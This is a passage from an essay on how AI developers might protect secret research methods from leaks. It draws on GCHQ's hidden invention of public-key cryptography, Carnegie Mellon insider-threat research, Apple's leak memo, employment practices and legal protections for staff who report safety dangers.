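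City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that OpenAI denied that it was responding to any particular breach. The article also mentioned increased friction among staff but gave no details, so it is weak evidence that the rules slowed anyone down.

No public count exists of leaks before and after the change, but the history of o1 offers a hint. Outsiders heard about the project ten months before its launch and learned its code name, yet experts still guessed wrong about the method after the launch. The tent may have protected the method better than the project's existence. Alternatively, the method may simply have been hard to guess, or OpenAI may have put up the tent only after the first leak.

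A simple formula explains why tents appeal to security staff. If each of *n* people who know a method has the same chance, *p*, of giving it away in a year, then:

chance that at least one of them does = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each person who knows a method has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away within a year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance that at least one of them gives it away in that time is 63%. If only 30 people know it, the chance is 3%. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough. If he is right, a developer could keep such a secret much more easily than one that its whole research staff needed.

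If each of the other 970 people wastes one day a year on something that those with access already know doesn't work, the developer loses about four years of a researcher's time. That loss is worth accepting to protect a method that gives months of lead time, but not to protect a minor trick, and each additional restricted group adds a similar loss. The developer may also miss an error because the person who would have spotted it didn't have access, which is harder to measure.

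The formula probably overstates the benefit of tents, because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk. The 30 people inside are the ones rivals most want to hire, and they have the most to gain from being known for the method. A developer could reduce the drawbacks of tents by copying the compromise at Los Alamos and letting its researchers discuss problems and failures freely with one another, but not launch dates or the exact settings of the main training run.

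### What GCHQ asked of three mathematicians

People who do secret work may watch outsiders become famous for something the insiders had already done. This happened at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects Britain's own.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces and banks spent a lot of money delivering keys safely. James Ellis of GCHQ realised that sharing a key might be unnecessary if the recipient took part in the encryption. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987 and kept secret for another decade, Ellis recalled that the question of whether this was possible came to him in bed one night, and that he took only a few minutes to prove that it was, in theory.

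Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, about six weeks after joining the agency. He laid the groundwork overnight, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them private and gives out their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it, and the primes are extremely hard to work out from the product.

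| Date | Inside GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | Ellis reports that the idea is possible | |
| November 1973 | Cocks reports a practical method | |
| January 1974 | Malcolm Williamson reports a different method | |
| August 1976 | Williamson writes up a simpler way for two people to agree on a key | |
| November 1976 | | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publish almost the same scheme |
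| 1977 | | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman describe a method very close to Cocks's |
| 1987 | GCHQ prepares to announce its work, then changes its mind | |
| December 1997 | | Cocks announces the work at a conference |

The Americans became famous. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* quotes a nomination crediting Diffie with having "created an entire new field of scientific inquiry". Cocks learned that others had rediscovered his method when he read about it in *Scientific American*. Rumours about GCHQ's work circulated for years, and he found it awkward when academics he worked with asked him about it. He told *Chalkdust* that there was also "some reassurance about being in the shadows".

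Singh explains in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that GCHQ dropped the 1987 announcement because a retired intelligence officer, Peter Wright, had just published embarrassing memoirs. Ellis died in November 1997, a month before the public heard what he had done.

Secrecy protected the method for about three and a half years, from Cocks's report until the Americans described theirs. The next 20 years of silence protected very little. Singh thinks that by the mid-1980s GCHQ had nothing to lose by talking and could have gained some customers. A developer could avoid such needless silence by checking every year whether a rival has published one of its secret methods, and then letting the people who found it first say so. A digital fingerprint of their original report would prove the date.

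Delayed credit can also go to the wrong person. Colleagues often credited Ellis with Williamson's simpler scheme because Ellis had described it internally, and he corrected them in his history. The NSA honoured all three men in 2021, after Ellis and Williamson had died. Its *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* wrongly credits Ellis with the method based on prime numbers, which Ellis had attributed to Cocks.

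Secrecy may also have hidden the invention's importance from its inventors. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British, who were thinking about military communications, never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. He also thinks they failed to see that their invention could be used to manage keys, but this seems wrong, because Ellis began with that problem. GCHQ considered using Cocks's method but decided it would be too slow and expensive on the computers of the time. Many more people outside GCHQ were looking for uses, although they had the same computers.

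### Credit from people who are allowed to know

Secret organisations have found partial substitutes for public credit. Ellis wrote that cryptographers work in closed communities large enough to maintain the quality of their research. He and his colleagues wrote signed and dated reports for one another, which he described as publications. Such a report gives its author expert readers and a record of her work, though not fame. An AI developer could run an internal journal and conference, though more people would then learn the secrets in each paper.

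The Manhattan Project filed patents in its inventors' names. One inventor told the Nuclear Museum that he believed the patents had been granted but never saw them, because they belonged to the government. At Los Alamos, the managers arranged for President Roosevelt to write a letter praising the staff's "excellent work" and asking them to guard it. A letter to a whole laboratory is easy to arrange, but it doesn't credit individuals for their contributions, so it may do more for morale than for anyone's career.

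The hope of future credit can also encourage discretion. Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer who investigated Oppenheimer's communist associations in 1943, suspected that he still had party ties but expected him to cooperate on security, partly to protect the honour he would receive if the bomb worked. This was only one officer's prediction, but it is consistent with a researcher's incentives. Someone who expects to become famous for a project when it ends has more to lose by dropping a hint that could damage it.

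Cocks thinks that academics who join an agency need training to give up glory. He said that nobody at a university presents a half-baked idea that doesn't work, whereas people at GCHQ want the solution and don't much mind whose it is. He may be describing only those who stayed, since anyone who cared a great deal about credit would probably have left or never applied.

As chief mathematician, Cocks also helped set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on projects that GCHQ directs. He wanted it to suit people with academic careers. Unlike internal journals and secret patents, a job like that lets researchers do some work that outsiders can see. An AI developer could similarly let its researchers spend part of their time on a less sensitive topic and publish the results. Neither GCHQ nor the Manhattan Project seems to have tested whether rewards reduced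 leaks.

### A survey of 23 organisations

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have come closer to testing whether treating staff well makes them less likely to harm their employer. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) contrasts rules, monitoring and punishment with "positive incentives" such as recognition, fair pay and supportive managers. The researchers studied the question in three ways.

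Researchers rated three disgruntled insiders from −2 to +2 on how absorbed they were in their jobs, how close they felt to their colleagues and how well they thought their employer supported them. All three felt unsupported, two were disengaged from their work, and only one got on badly with colleagues. With three cases, the results could only help the researchers decide what to study next.

A survey asked members of a group of insider-threat specialists about their own organisations, with one respondent for each, and received 23 usable responses. Theft and sabotage involving computers seemed to be less common where staff seemed to feel better supported. Each extra point on a five-point scale of support was associated with about one point less misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). Fairness had a weaker association, about 0.35 points.

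One simulation modelled an organisation of about 1,000 people with six insider incidents in 20 years. Halving the rate at which people became dissatisfied and raising by half the rate at which dissatisfied people recovered cut the number of incidents by half.

The survey result is statistically significant but could be misleading. The specialists estimated both how their colleagues felt and how often those colleagues misbehaved. Someone who thinks badly of his employer may give it poor marks for both, which would create a correlation even if support made no difference. Incidents could also reduce support, if a company clamps down on everybody after a theft. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. They recruited respondents through personal contacts and say the result can't be generalised.

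In the simulation, a fixed 0.2% of disgruntled employees attack each year. If better management leaves fewer people disgruntled, the number of simulated attacks has to fall, so the result adds no evidence that better management prevents attacks.

The study also concerns people who are angry with their employers, but many leakers aren't. In the earlier Carnegie Mellon research on stolen intellectual property, only a third of those who acted alone had shown any dissatisfaction. A happy engineer might describe a training method to a friend because she is proud of it. Praise could make this more likely if it encouraged her to think of the method as hers.

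There is still a case for better treatment, because it costs little and has other benefits, such as keeping good staff. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article on the same approach, argues that an organisation can't keep tightening controls without eventually losing its employees' goodwill. Condon's resignation is an example. A developer could test the approach by rewarding secret work in some teams and not others, then comparing how many people leave and how many secrets turn up outside the company.

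### Apple's warning to its staff

In April 2018 Apple sent its employees a long memo warning them about leaks. Bloomberg soon published the full text, which also appeared in Fortune's *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018). Apple said it had caught 29 leakers in 2017 and that 12 of them had been arrested. They included employees, contractors and people working for suppliers.

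Apple also said that many leakers don't set out to leak. Journalists, analysts and bloggers befriend them on LinkedIn, Twitter or Facebook and then start to pry. "While it may seem flattering to be approached," the company wrote, "it's important to remember that you're getting played." This is a good, short description of elicitation that would be easy to adapt for AI researchers. Apple left out recruiters and engineers from rival companies, whom a researcher is more likely to want to impress.

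Apple caught 29 leakers, but that figure doesn't show how many it missed. If it caught half of them, there were 58 in total, and if it caught one in 20, there were 580. After Apple held a confidential meeting on leaks in 2017, publications still revealed details of the iPhone X, a new watch, a headset and several other products. Apple said that its work with suppliers had nearly eliminated thefts from factories. This may be true, since missing prototypes are much easier to count than leaks made in conversation.

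Two of the leakers Apple caught had apparently believed they would get away with it. One had told a reporter about a meeting that hundreds of engineers attended and thousands more heard about. If other leakers think like this, making detection more likely, or just better known, should deter some of them. But Apple reported only what it had heard from people it had already caught, who may have found it easier to admit that they misjudged the risk than that they were vain.

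The threat of arrest was less convincing. Warren Braunig, a trade-secret lawyer quoted by MacDailyNews (2018), doubted that any of the 12 arrests were for talking to reporters. He said that talking to the press probably breaks a confidentiality agreement but isn't a crime, unlike stealing trade secrets for a competitor or hacking into a company's systems. He called the arrest figure "an over-the-top scare tactic". Chris Baker, a lawyer for an employee whom Google had fired, told Bloomberg that companies define confidential information so widely that employees keep quiet even about things they have a right to discuss, such as working conditions.

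Secrecy warnings to AI researchers would work better if they were narrower. If a lab tells researchers that everything is secret, they have to guess what matters. They would know when to stop talking if the lab told them instead that they can discuss any published paper, but not which experiments failed last month.

### Interviews, exits and notice periods

Such guidance would help most in job interviews, and the hiring company is best placed to make them safer. The company can tell candidates in writing not to bring or describe anything confidential. It can ask about published work or set a new problem, and have its interviewers change the subject if a candidate starts to reveal too much. A new problem partly avoids Arrow's paradox because the candidate shows her skill without disclosing a former employer's secrets. This approach works less well for senior people, because their value may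 lie in judgement about very large training runs, and an interviewer can't test that judgement in an afternoon.

Judge Lin's ruling in the xAI case gives a company little legal reason to do this, but the company does have a practical reason. A candidate who reveals her current employer's methods in an interview may later reveal the new company's methods in the same way.

Her current employer can also help by agreeing with her on a short description of her secret work that she may show anyone. "Led a team of six that made training more reliable" would give an interviewer something to ask about without revealing how the team did it. If a manager confirms the description, she also has less need to prove herself with details.

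When someone resigns, an exit review usually has a few parts:

1. Security staff check what she has downloaded recently. More than half of the thieves in the Carnegie Mellon cases stole within a month of resigning, so the last few weeks deserve the most attention.
2. She returns devices and documents, and the company closes her accounts the same day.
3. Someone who knows her work tells her which methods and results are still secret, and for how long.

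It is easy to skip a specific conversation with a departing employee about what she must keep secret. Many companies just ask her to sign something, but a signature is weak protection, as Google learned from Linwei Ding. The conversation won't stop a thief, but it may help an honest person who isn't sure which of her knowledge is her own skill and which is her employer's secret.

An employer can also keep paying a departing employee's salary while they wait to join a rival. During this notice period, sometimes called garden leave, the employee has no access to new work, so what they know goes out of date. Like a publication embargo, the wait can protect a method only until the rival would have found it independently.

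Suppose that a researcher earns $1 million a year and her employer pays her $500,000 not to work elsewhere for six months after she leaves. If only one in five departing employees would have passed on anything valuable, the employer spends $2.5 million for each disclosure it delays. This could be worthwhile for someone who knows an unreleased method, but it would be a waste of money for most of the staff. It also doesn't stop her from telling her friends what she knows during those six months.

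A non-compete clause forbids a former employee from working for a competitor, and the employer often pays nothing in return. California law makes such clauses void in almost all employment contracts, so AI developers there can't use them to keep researchers away from rivals. An employer can offer to pay a researcher to wait before joining a rival, but the researcher can generally still resign and start the new job.

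The ban on non-competes makes leaks harder to prevent, because it is much easier to see where someone works than to find out what they say there. But a non-compete punishes people who would have kept every secret as much as those who wouldn't. Employees would also find it harder to leave a developer that ignored safety warnings.

### Protecting reports of danger

Every control in this section could also stop someone from reporting a danger. A researcher without access to a project may never learn that a model failed a test, and one with access may think that a confidentiality agreement forbids her from mentioning the failure.

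American law gives them some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the law at issue in xAI's suit against OpenAI, protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This doesn't help if the danger breaks no law, which may be true of many dangers from AI.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers part of that gap. Under the act, developers of the most advanced models may not prevent employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or punish them for doing so. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate, but the act does not list journalists. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may have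 to rely on weaker, more general laws.

A developer can write its own rules to protect methods without hiding danger. Suppose an engineer learns that a new model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent and that her managers plan to release it anyway.

| What she could disclose | Would it help a rival train a better model? | A sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed the test, and managers knew | Hardly at all | She may report it, and no agreement may forbid this |
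| The full test results | A little | She may give them to a regulator in confidence |
| The training data that caused the problem | Possibly a lot | She may give it to a regulator that needs it to understand the danger, but not publish it |
| The model's instructions for making the nerve agent | No, but they could help a poisoner | She may show them only to officials who handle such information |

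A promise never to criticise the company would fail this test because it protects the company's reputation, not a technical secret. A rule requiring permission before any report would also fail, since the person who gives permission may be the subject of the report.

Some facts, such as how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, are both warnings and commercial secrets. A developer that wants to protect reports of danger has to accept small losses of secrecy, as Anthropic did with METR's estimate.

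The rule shouldn't depend on why she speaks. Her motives may be mixed, as they were for the leakers in Herbig's data, and a company will always be tempted to call a critic vain. The judge at Morison's trial ruled that motive was irrelevant, and a rule on safety reports can also ignore it and depend on what she disclosed and to whom. A regulator has no model to train and can't offer her a job at a rival, but an interviewer at a rival can use her method and reward her for it, so a claim that the interview was a safety report would be hard to believe.
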